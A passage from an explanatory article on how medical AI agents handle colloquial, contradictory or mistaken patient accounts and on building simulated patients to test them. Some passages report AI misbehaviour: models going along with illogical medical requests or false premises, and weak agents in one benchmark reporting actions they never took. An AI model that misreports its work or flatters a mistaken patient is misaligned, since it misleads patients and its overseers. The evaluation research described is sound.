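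Deleting words harmed performance most. In a breakdown covering 72 of the combinations, all four collapses came from deletions, and no deletion improved a score. This is to be expected, because deletion removes facts as well as changing the wording. In one sample question, a patient's "scleral icterus" (a yellowing of the eyes) became the patient's "scleral".

Some of the improvements are also misleading. The reference answer for one abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm" (tumour), which was equally sensible. The model switched to the reference answer when the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", which removed the evidence for its first label. The tasks also limit what the study can show about patients, since the models classified tweets and medical abstracts and answered questions about clinical notes, but didn't have to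 advise anyone.

### The same illness in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, retold whole cases rather than only adding surface errors. They had a Gemini model rewrite each of 1,000 MedQA questions in three voices: a clinical one, a socioeconomic one that framed the illness with worries about money and work, and a cultural one that framed it with family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate language model checked that each retelling included every original fact, and the researchers regenerated any that failed. Three physicians rated 300 of the retellings and flagged no missing or altered facts. One gave every retelling full marks for realism, so the check may have been lenient.

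Twelve open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, answered all 3,000 versions. They had between 3 and 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size. Mean accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Singh and colleagues define the gap as clinical accuracy minus the average of the other two:

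$$\text{gap} = 63.5 - \frac{54.6 + 53.1}{2} = 63.5 - 53.85 = 9.65 \text{ points}$$

The paper reports a 9.6-point drop in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.2 to 11.0. The models' error rate rose from 36.5% to about 46.2%, or 26% more wrong answers. All 12 models did worse in both patient voices, and 23 of the 24 McNemar tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

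Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy did not drop detectably less. The correlation between model size and the drop in accuracy with each model's worse patient voice was −0.06. The largest model, Mistral-Small-24B, had the fourth-largest drop, and the medical model MedGemma-4B had the second-largest. With only 12 models, this comparison could have missed a modest benefit of size.

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful, and the correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a form of dementia that affects behaviour early. The clinical version says that he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. In the socioeconomic version he says plainly that he "ain't seeing things",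 and 8 of 11 again chose Lewy body dementia. The researchers' explanation, that the models read the metaphor about phantoms as a symptom, therefore cannot fully account for the change in answers.

### What the checks rule out

The patient voices differed from the clinical one in more than style. The clinical retellings averaged 117 words, against 261 and 301 for the others. Almost all the clinical versions gave the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the others did. The main model judge found at least one medically relevant addition, such as a home remedy, in 86% of the socioeconomic and 79% of the cultural versions, compared with 23% of the clinical ones. Singh and colleagues therefore measured the gap again on subsets of the questions:

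| Questions included | Number | Gap in points (95% interval where given) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Shorter half of the retellings | about 500 | 9.4 |
| Longer half of the retellings | about 500 | 9.8 |
| Age given as a number in both patient voices | 299 | 8.5 |
| At most one relevant addition in each patient voice | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given and at most one addition | 106 | 6.5 (2.6 to 10.5) |
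| Original vignette included word for word, socioeconomic voice only | 84 | 6.8 (3.2 to 10.6) |

Length appears to explain none of the gap, and a missing age explains a small part of it. Added content is harder to rule out as a cause because nearly every question had some. The gap did not grow with the number of additions under any of the three model judges. But under the strictest judge, only 8 questions had no relevant addition in either patient voice, so the study provides little evidence about what the gap would be without additions.

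The most telling check comes from 84 socioeconomic retellings in which the Gemini model accidentally pasted the whole original vignette after the patient's story. The tested models scored 6.8 points lower on these than on the clinical versions, even though they had every original sentence. That is about three quarters of the full 8.9-point drop for the socioeconomic voice (63.5 − 54.6). Missing facts cannot explain this drop, but the patient's story could have distracted the models, through either its voice or the details it added. The 84 cases were also not a random sample.

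Even with these checks, the study cannot isolate the effect of voice. The researchers generated the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90, and the higher temperature makes the writing more varied. The patient versions are also in the first person, while the clinical versions are in the third. Only 30% of the socioeconomic and 58% of the cultural versions contain the original question word for word. In the shopkeeper's version, "What's going on with me?" replaces the exam question about the most likely diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the study lacks a control consisting of a neutral paraphrase written at the same temperature and length, and they describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings.

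No patient wrote any of the retellings, and they sound odd because they must keep every fact. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper recites his blood pressure, his pulse and his score on a memory test in a speech about shy birds and tangled looms. Real patients would leave out most of these details, and few would talk that way. Every perturbation test faces this trade-off, because if the retelling dropped facts to sound more realistic, a fall in accuracy could not be attributed to wording alone. The 9.6-point drop is therefore evidence that models read such accounts less well than clinical prose, but it does not predict how much accuracy an agent will lose with the public. The same models did better when they first restated the account as a clinical vignette, which also suggests that they had trouble reading the original.

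### Searching for a wording that fails

A tester can also have a program search for rewrites that make the model fail, rather than choosing the rewrites in advance. Automated red-teaming frameworks such as DAS (dynamic, automatic and systematic) do this. The program starts with a case that the model answers correctly, changes it, and submits it again. If the model still answers correctly, the program tries another change. This can uncover weaknesses that the testers didn't anticipate, and it keeps a test useful after its original questions have leaked into training data.

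The resulting failure rate means something different from the rates above. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, and the chances are independent, then a search through 20 rewrites succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The same model could fail on 5% of rewrites overall, while a search could find a rewrite that makes it fail in 64% of cases. Alkaeed and colleagues report both kinds of figure for this reason. One is the share of a case's rewrites that change the model's answer, and the other records whether any rewrite changes the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The first is closer to the risk a patient faces in a single conversation.

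A search also requires a more careful audit. The easiest way to change a model's answer is to change the facts, so a program that keeps rewriting until the answer changes will tend to find rewrites that altered a fact by mistake. If one rewrite in 50 alters a fact, a search through 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one. A clinician should read the rewrites that changed the answer rather than a random sample of all of them.

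There is little evidence on current frontier models. The MIT experiments on care advice used GPT-4, GPT-4o and open models, Singh and colleagues tested models with up to 24 billion parameters, and Alkaeed and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion. Newer models may well be steadier. Larger models were no steadier between 3 and 24 billion parameters, but that neither supports nor rules out an improvement in newer ones. Alkaeed and colleagues also found that medical training made some models steadier and others less so. These results come from English text. The multilingual benchmark CLINIC includes colloquial wording, but slang rarely survives translation, so a tester whose patients write in Spanish or Hindi needs someone who speaks the language to write and check the colloquial versions. Because models can differ as much as MedGemma and Qwen do, the only figure worth relying on is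 one from the agent that patients will use.

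## Testing vague, contradictory and mistaken accounts

Perturbation tests do not cover patients who leave out a decisive fact, contradict themselves or get something wrong. An agent should often respond to such patients with a question, so testers have to decide in advance which messages call for one. A list of the ways an agent can fail is also helpful.

### Six ways to mishandle an unclear account

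The man who hit his head in the kitchen could trigger any of these failures. The messages are invented.

| Failure | Part of his message | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap by assumption | "whacked my head, bit of a headache" | Assumes he takes no blood thinner and tells him to rest |
| Choosing one of two contradictory statements | "not on any tablets. just had my apixaban" | Treats him as taking no medicines |
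| Adopting the patient's own diagnosis | "its only a tension headache, get them all the time" | Gives advice on tension headaches |
| Accepting a false premise | "skipped my apixaban today so a bleed isnt a worry" | Agrees that the risk has gone |
| Fixing on an incidental word | "slipped getting the wifes migraine tablets" | Discusses migraine |
| Misreading what the patient wants | "can i take something n sleep it off" | Recommends a sleeping pill |

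*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) provides the best measurements of how models fill gaps in a patient's history. Auger and Scott generated transcripts of headache consultations covering 33 diagnoses and controlled how many of 40 clinical features each contained. When asked about head scans and lumbar punctures (spinal taps), a model could reply that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 gave that reply in 5.2% of decisions with the full history, and in only 13.8% when 80% of the features were missing. For conditions that threaten life or sight, it recommended routine follow-up or self-management in 7.0% of cases with the full history and 42.9% with the sparsest history.

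The researchers think the models treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. But the triage test was harsher than the figures suggest, because it offered four levels of care and no option to ask for more information, and an emergency stripped of most of its features can look like an ordinary headache. Doctors given the same transcripts and options would have missed some emergencies too, but the study did not test any doctors. The groups were also small, apparently with just over 40 emergencies at each level.

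A model that can ask questions may still not ask the right ones. Hua and colleagues, who wrote the scripted opening about vomiting and food poisoning, also ran that case with a simulated patient who gave clinical facts only when asked. Without special instructions, the models uncovered the patient's diabetes before the scripted mention of skipped insulin in one of three runs. In the calf pain case, they uncovered the long car ride that made a blood clot more likely in every run.

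A patient's mistaken self-diagnosis can be harder to spot than missing information, because the account seems complete. In an example from *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (2025), a patient asks for cough medicine and blames a month-long dry cough on the after-effects of a virus. The patient also mentions a long flight, a swollen leg and getting tired on the stairs, which together suggest a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The test's answer key calls this a contradiction, but mistaken explanations are better treated as a separate category. A contradiction requires the agent to find out which statement is true, whereas here every reported symptom may be true and the agent has to consider other causes.

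False premises can go uncorrected even in answers that doctors rate highly. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians gave GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real patients' questions an average score of 4.13, against 3.20 for human social workers, but noticed that models often answered questions built on a misconception without correcting it. Lack of knowledge need not be the cause. A study described in Mass General Brigham's *large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* found that models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to object. A tester can measure how often false premises go uncorrected by listing the false assumptions in each question and marking whether the reply addresses each one, as the model judge does in *MedRedFlag* (2026).

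The evidence on incidental words is mostly anecdotal. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes a doctor's prompt about a woman who starts coughing and is only later prescribed enalapril, a blood-pressure drug known for causing a dry cough. Eleven of 13 models failed every time, typically by attributing the cough to the drug, although the cough came first and the prompt told them to ask for clarification. This is a single prompt, but testers could easily write similar ones that mention a well-known side effect and give a timeline that rules out the drug as the cause.

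A single ambiguous verb can lead a model to misread a patient's intention. In another of Hua and colleagues' scripts, a 60-year-old with stomach pain writes "im foing to drink and sleep", meaning alcohol. OpenAI's model interpreted this as water and replied that small sips were a good idea.

### How often models fail in ordinary consultations

Examples like these show what can happen, but not how often. For *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CPB-Bench, from difficult moments in existing consultations. It has 692 dialogues from four datasets. 595 are real online consultations in Chinese and 97 are role-played ones in English, so the benchmark contains no messages from real English-speaking patients.

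GPT-4o searched the dialogues for four behaviours. Two people reviewed everything it found, and a third settled disagreements. Each of 11 models then read a dialogue up to the difficult message and wrote the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and people again made the final decision. Each rate in the last column is the number of failures divided by the number of replies, with 11 replies per dialogue.

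| Patient behaviour | Dialogues | The reply fails if the model | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory information | 91 | uses it without resolving the conflict | 100 | 10.0% |
| False medical claim | 65 | accepts it without correction | 25 | 3.5% |
| Self-diagnosis | 275 | relies on it without checking | 40 | 1.3% |
| Resistance to care | 261 | gives in without exploring the refusal | 24 | 0.8% |

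Dialogues with contradictions make up only 13% of the total but account for more than half of the 189 failures. In one such dialogue, a doctor asks whether a baby has had any new foods. The parent says they added a little millet porridge, then says they haven't added any foods. Perhaps the parent doesn't count porridge as food, and one question would settle it. Models that failed on contradictions often accepted one of the two statements and carried on.

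By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, failed 68 times, GPT-4 failed 22 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10 times, and GPT-5 failed on two of 692 difficult messages. The low counts for strong models are evidence against a general claim that language models are fragile when patients are unclear, and models have improved since.

These counts are a minimum, however, because people confirmed failures only among the 252 replies that GPT-4o had flagged. In a separate check, people reviewed the flagged replies and a sample of 440 that GPT-4o had passed, and found that GPT-4o had judged 77.89% of the combined set correctly. If that set included all 252 flagged replies, GPT-4o would have passed about 90 bad replies, or a fifth of the 440. The true failure rates could then be several times higher. Testers who use a model judge as a filter should have people read a random sample of the replies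 it passes.

Li and colleagues also had a simulated patient continue each of the 189 failed conversations to see whether the models would correct their mistakes. The models did so in only 4. The simulated patient kept to the original patient's facts and concerns and had no particular reason to return to the problem, so the model had to correct itself without prompting. Real patients might object to the bad advice, or they might act on it. Testers should not assume that a longer conversation will repair a bad first reply.

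### Edited contradictions and implausible measurements

Natural dialogues contain few examples of any one problem, so Li and colleagues also edited some to contain more. For contradictions, they wrote 50 conflicting statements about a child's health and put them into real consultations. In some versions the parent described the child first as healthy and then as ill, and in others the order was reversed. GPT-5 failed 9 times when the description of illness came last and 15 times when the reassurance came last, apparently out of 50 each. GPT-4 failed 40 and 38 times, respectively. GPT-5 is much less reliable on blunt, deliberately written contradictions than its two failures in natural dialogue suggest.

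Some of these failures are more dangerous than others. When the report of illness came last, the ten models failed 247 times. In 175 of those failures, the model treated the child as ill, which breaks the rule about resolving conflicts but errs on the safe side. When the reassurance came last, the models failed 250 times, treating the child as healthy in 63 cases and ignoring the conflict in 88. A test that uses only one order could therefore make a model look safer or more careless than it is.

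The other set of edits was inspired by a patient who said their diabetes was "under control" with a blood sugar of 800, which is far above normal and can be an emergency. The researchers inserted 50 abnormal measurements into dialogues while keeping the patient's confident tone. A reply failed if it did not question or address the measurement.

| Model | Failures out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 |
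| GPT-4 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 4 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |

The results do not include GPT-5. In most failures, the model either reassured the patient that the value was fine or moved on without mentioning it. The reasoning versions of Qwen and DeepSeek did better than the ordinary versions here, but not on the natural dialogues. A clinician should revise the severity labels before anyone reuses the set. The list rates a thyroid hormone (TSH) reading of 18 as life-threatening, for example, when it usually means an underactive thyroid that needs treatment but not emergency care.

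### When the agent acts on an unclear request

An agent can cover two readings of a message in a written reply, but it must choose one to make a tool call. If a patient with two bookings writes "cancel my thursday one, actually the blood test", an agent that only gives advice can explain how to cancel either. An agent with calendar access must choose which appointment to cancel, and the patient may not discover a mistake until they arrive. A wrong entry in a medical record can also mislead anyone who reads it later.

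*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with the PhysAssistBench benchmark. Its loose requests come from physicians, not patients, so it is indirect evidence about patient-facing agents. The benchmark has 324 sessions of four requests each, built from real hospital records. The model must turn each request into exact queries or entries in a standard record format, and it can also call a tool that returns a patient's answers to interview questions.

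The physician's later requests in each session are vague in one of three ways: they use a pronoun for something mentioned earlier, omit the verb, or refer to the whole situation with a phrase like "given all this". Du and colleagues wrote an explicit version of every request and tested eight models on both versions. Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points with pronouns, 2.2 with missing verbs and 5.3 with references to the whole situation. These losses are modest, and the models often inferred the physician's meaning from context.

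When requests to change the record lacked a verb, models did worse than the averages suggest, scoring 55.6% against 87.2% and 90.7% for the other two kinds of loose request. Without a verb, "and the potassium" could be an instruction to order a test or a request to check a result. The requests also differed in content, so the missing verb may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that testers should count failures on actions that change something separately from failures on look-ups, and check whether the agent confirms an unclear change before making it. They should also inspect the record afterwards, because PhysAssistBench scores tool use through the final answer, and an agent can describe an order correctly after entering it wrongly.

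All 14 models scored lower on requests that involved interviewing the patient than on those that needed only the record, by 26.4 points on average. Patients' vague answers may explain part of the gap, but the interview requests also required the models to decide what to ask and to combine several sources, which is harder even when patients answer clearly.

### Scoring the decision to ask

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models ask for more information when they should. The benchmark reveals each case in up to three stages and classifies the reply at each stage as asking for information or recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. When asking was the right action, only 19.0% of replies across 11 models were classified as asking. This rose to 33.5% when the researchers told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending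 a non-urgent appointment too early.

Each reply received only one label, so the 81% may include replies that also asked a question. When a user wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, listed reasons to call 911, and asked only at the end whether the room was spinning. The benchmark also limited replies to 300 tokens (about 225 words), which may have cut off some closing questions. It would be fairer to record separately whether each reply asked a question and whether it gave an answer, as the judge does in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions in general. Tests of clinical agents should also record which came first, since some patients will stop reading once they have advice.

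The tester then has to define when a question is needed. A question is worth asking if its possible answers would lead to different dispositions and the difference is worth the delay. Suppose clinicians give a cost of 10 to wrongly keeping the man from the kitchen at home, 3 to a needless hospital trip and 1 to an extra question. If $p$ is the chance that he takes a blood thinner, the expected costs are

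$$\text{rest at home: } 10p \qquad \text{hospital: } 3(1-p) \qquad \text{ask, then advise: } 1$$

Asking has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 10% and 67%. Below that range the agent can reasonably advise rest, and above it the agent should send him to hospital without waiting. This assumes that he answers correctly. If many users abandon the chat when asked, the expected loss from asking is greater than 1.

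The same penalties can be used to score an agent on three versions of his message. In this invented example, $p$ is 20% when he says nothing about medicines, and the penalty for asking a question is 4 when he has already mentioned the apixaban, because asking delays urgent care.

| What he has written | Agent asks about medicines | Agent advises rest | Agent sends him to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
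| Nothing about medicines | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Takes none, and his wife can watch him | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Takes apixaban | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Total if the agent always does this | 6 | 12 | 5.4 |

An agent that chooses correctly each time has a total penalty of 1. An agent with a total above 5.4 does worse than a rule that sends everyone to hospital, so a tester should always calculate the totals for such fixed rules. An agent that always asks a question would get full marks if tested only on the vague message, and its mistakes would show up only on the other two messages.

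Real results show how much depends on the weights. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, ran five models on 135 stages from CARE-Bench, 37 of which called for a question. When the models had to choose among the four actions, they recognised between 0 and 10 of the 37. One of them, a decision model called Jev, recognised 3. The researchers then asked Jev a separate question, whether the information was sufficient, and it caught 36 of the 37 but also flagged 54 of the other 98 needlessly. A stricter cut-off, chosen on other cases, gave a result in between. If a missed question costs $w$ times as much as a needless one, the total cost is $w \times \text{missed} + \text{needless}$:

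| Rule for Jev | Missed (of 37) | Needless (of 98) | Cost at $w=1$ | Cost at $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among four actions | 34 | 1 | 35 | 171 |
| Separate question | 1 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| Separate question, stricter cut-off | 11 | 15 | 26 | 70 |
| Always ask | 0 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The stricter cut-off is best when the two errors count equally, and the lenient one is best once a missed question counts about four times as much as the other error. Clinicians should therefore set the weight $w$ before anyone sees the results. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting for missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. Testers should keep the wording of the sufficiency question fixed, because rewording it changed at least 15 of Jev's 135 decisions in a follow-up.

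An agent can ask at the right moment and still ask a poor question. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) rates questions to clinicians about their notes from 0 to 5 on five scales: the harm the gap could do, the effort needed to answer, how specific the question is, whether the answer is available, and whether the record already contains it. These scales adapt easily to questions for patients. "Do you take anything that thins your blood, such as apixaban or warfarin?" would score well on all five, whereas "Tell me your medical history" takes a lot of effort to answer and may not bring up the drug. For longer conversations, *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also records how often a model reaches the turn limit without committing to an answer.

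Good questions should not make up for a missed emergency. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a separate safety flag to any reply that breaks a critical requirement set in advance, and high scores elsewhere cannot cancel it. If the man has written that he takes apixaban, a reply that asks three well-phrased questions but does not advise him to go to hospital should receive the flag.

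## Building simulated patients and checking them against real ones

A patient simulator can answer an agent's questions, such as whether the man who hit his head in the kitchen takes a blood thinner, so the test also covers what the agent does with the answers. But most evidence suggests that simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones.

### How a patient simulator works

The tester gives the patient model four things, shown here with invented entries for the man in the kitchen:

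| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hidden case file | Aged 58; slipped this morning and hit the back of his head; no blackout or vomiting; mild headache; takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation |
| Persona | Low health literacy; knows he takes "a heart tablet" but not its name; tired and irritable |
| Disclosure rules | Mentions the bump and the headache at once; mentions the tablet only in reply to a question about medicines |
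| Stopping rule | Leaves once he has a clear instruction, or after eight messages |

A patient model shouldn't be given the whole case file, because if it had the diagnosis, it could steer the conversation towards it. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) divides each case among four language models. The patient model gets the symptoms and history, a "measurement" model gets the examination and test results, a moderator gets the correct diagnosis, and the doctor model being tested gets only its instructions.

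No case file covers every question. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, which introduced CRAFT-MD, found that their simulated patient almost never contradicted its file. When a question went beyond the file, the patient either had no information to give or denied the symptom, which amounts to inventing a medical fact. If the kitchen file did not mention medicines and the simulated man said he took none, an agent that had been careful enough to ask would get a false answer. The file therefore needs an entry for everything that could change the disposition, and the simulator should answer "I don't know" to the rest.

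*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed patient personas to test agents that explain care instructions to patients leaving hospital. Each of its 320 simulated patients has one of three education levels, high or low health literacy, one of five personalities (such as anxious, distrustful or inclined to play things down) and poor, partial or accurate recall of their medical history. The personality and recall traits draw partly on PatientSim, a simulator that Kyung and colleagues published in 2025. Anxious and distrustful patients understood less of the discharge plan with all eight models tested.

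A patient model may also refuse to play its role. Schmidgall and colleagues told some simulated patients to distrust the doctor because of traits such as gender, race or religion. In their gender-bias tests, GPT-4 openly refused to do this in 25 of 215 dialogues.

The rules for what a simulated patient discloses largely determine how hard the test is. CRAFT-MD's patient reveals facts only in reply to questions. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the simulated patient believes a wrong diagnosis and mentions every fact, but stresses those that support it. This suits a test of self-diagnosis because missing information can't explain an agent's failure. Explicit rules like these are easy to audit. If the rules don't specify what the patient model should withhold, a tester may not be able to tell whether an agent asked good questions or was lucky.

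The stopping rule also affects the score. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 diagnosed 25% of patients correctly with 10 exchanges, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. DischargeBench uses another language model to decide when a session is complete. This model also reviews every patient message and can correct the patient or make it try again, but it never intervenes on the tested agent's side of the conversation.

### From exam questions to conversations

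CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic set the pattern for these tests. Johri and colleagues turned 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, into conversations in which a model questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis. All four models in the main comparison did worse in conversation than with the vignettes. GPT-4, the most accurate, had these scores:

| What GPT-4 had to go on | Four answer choices | No answer choices |
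|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A summary of what the patient revealed | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's first description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summaries make it possible to divide the loss into $V - S$ and $S - C$, the split suggested earlier for tests with human participants. With four answer choices, it is

$$82.0 - 62.7 = \underbrace{(82.0 - 66.9)}_{\text{facts that never came out: } 15.1} + \underbrace{(66.9 - 62.7)}_{\text{how the facts arrived: } 4.2}$$

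About four fifths of the loss came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained, and the share rose to nearly all of it when there were no answer choices. However, a language model wrote the summaries and may have left out some facts that GPT-4 did obtain. The 4.2 points are also probably too low for real patients, whose messages are harder to read than a simulator's.

The scores without answer choices need some caution. Medical experts found that some of the public skin-disease cases had several possible diagnoses without the choices, which partly explains the low scores. The drop in scores from vignettes to conversation is better supported, since *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* also found it with neurosurgery board exam questions.

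AgentClinic points to the same cause. GPT-4 uncovered 67% of the relevant information on average, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. But three human doctors who took the test under the same rules correctly diagnosed an average of 54% of cases, about the same as GPT-4. With three doctors, the margin of error is nearly 30 points, so the comparison is weak. Still, if doctors find these patients hard to diagnose, some of the difficulty may come from the simulation, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model would do badly in a clinic.

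PatientAgentBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends the method by giving the agent tools to use as well as a patient to talk to. Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios. The share of conversations with acceptable triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. The weakest models also reported actions they had never taken, a fault that only a test with working tools can catch. The strongest models failed on safety or on the accuracy of their actions in 1–3% of cases.

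MedPI models the patient's state of mind in more detail. Fajardo and colleagues gave each of 366 simulated patients a set of memories drawn from a synthetic medical record. After every message from the doctor, a separate model scores the patient's mood on 27 emotions, which influence what the patient recalls and withholds. Nine models held 7,097 conversations with these patients, each limited to 50 messages in total. The list of emotions includes awe and nostalgia but not shame or embarrassment, which are common reasons for keeping something from a doctor. The added detail does not necessarily make the simulated patients more realistic, so their behaviour still has to be compared with that of real patients.

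### Simulated users compared with people

Bean and colleagues made the most direct comparison of simulated and human users in medicine by repeating their Oxford experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated user had the case description and the same two questions to answer, and consulted one of the same three chatbots. The researchers ran each combination of case and chatbot ten times, which produced 300 conversations.

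The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of runs and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, compared with less than 34.5% and 44.2% for the human participants. On disposition, the simulated users did about as well as the chatbots given the whole case (56.3%), so the simulation did not show the drop in accuracy that occurs when real people use the chatbots. One likely reason is that a language model playing a layperson still has its medical knowledge and can use it when picking the final answer.

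The simulated users also varied far too little. For disposition, 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot had either ten right answers or ten wrong ones. If each run had an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time. With a 43% chance, roughly the human average, ten identical results would occur less than 1% of the time. The paper's 5.6-point margin of error for the 57.3% figure treats the 300 conversations as independent, but each set of ten runs was in effect one patient repeated. For predicting results on other cases, it would be fairer to count 30 results, which gives a margin of about 18 points. A tester with a fixed budget would therefore learn more by adding cases and personas than by repeating the same ones.

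The researchers also checked whether people did well on the same cases as simulated users. The table shows their regression slopes. A slope of 0.33 means that people scored 33 points higher on a case that simulated users always got right than on one that simulated users always got wrong.

| Chatbot | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
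| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated scores weakly predicted which cases would be hard for people on disposition, but not on conditions. Each slope is based on only ten cases, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. The simulator was also simple, with a case description but no detailed persona, and a better one might predict more.

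*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger comparison from customer service, in which 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 airline and shopping tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people.

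The researchers call this an "easy mode". A real customer might say only that they need help with a return, whereas a simulator often supplies the name, the email address, the order number and the date in one message. Simulators also write in full, polite sentences, and when the agent makes a mistake they tend to try another approach rather than complain. The paper gives these figures for GPT-4o:

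| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing one habit at a time. UserLM-8B, the paper's example of a simulator that gives too much detail, gave nearly twice as many names and numbers per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's poor grasp of its instructions. Some of the failures with people may also have happened because paid participants misread their assigned task, which a customer with a real order would be less likely to do.

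Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. The problem could be worse in medicine. An airline agent must identify a booking before changing it, so it has to ask for any identifying details the customer leaves out. But if the simulator doesn't mention the apixaban unprompted, a clinical agent can advise the man to rest without ever learning about it.

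Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings and tested the new instructions on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human users.

### Five ways to check realism

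The most common check is to ask clinicians. Three doctors rated 20 AgentClinic conversations. They gave the patients an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism and complained that the patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. The doctors' initials match those of three of the paper's authors, so this was not an independent review. Jang and colleagues had two emergency physicians talk to 48 of their simulated patients and rate whether each one's personality, education, health literacy, recall and medical story matched its description. Talking to the patient is a better check than reading a transcript because the physician can test whether the patient reveals facts too easily. But clinicians who meet patients one at a time can miss a lack of variety. For example, each of Bean and colleagues' ten identical results might have looked plausible on its own.

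Another check is whether people can tell real from simulated. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students ten dialogues with a human patient and ten with a GPT-4o patient. The students correctly identified 81% of the human dialogues but only 42% of the simulated ones, which the researchers read as a sign of realism. The low figure partly reflects a habit of answering "human". It is more informative to compare how often the students gave that answer for each kind of dialogue:

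| | Human dialogues judged human | Simulated dialogues judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 78% | 68% |
| With a hint | 85% | 48% |

Without help, the students could barely tell the GPT-4o patients from the human ones. They found it much easier after a short hint that computers write more formally, avoid "um" and give longer answers. A language model under test might pick up on the same cues. Doctors played the human patients, so the study does not show that GPT-4o could pass for a real patient.

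Linguistic comparison measures such cues directly. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the doctor's lines from 21 acted consultations about breathing problems and compared their replies with the actors' replies. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. All ten models had a more varied vocabulary than the actors, used fewer fillers such as "um" and kept closer to the doctor's question. No model was the most human on every measure, so a tester has to decide which differences matter. A simulator that always answers the exact question is a serious problem for a test of unclear language, because real patients often answer a different one.

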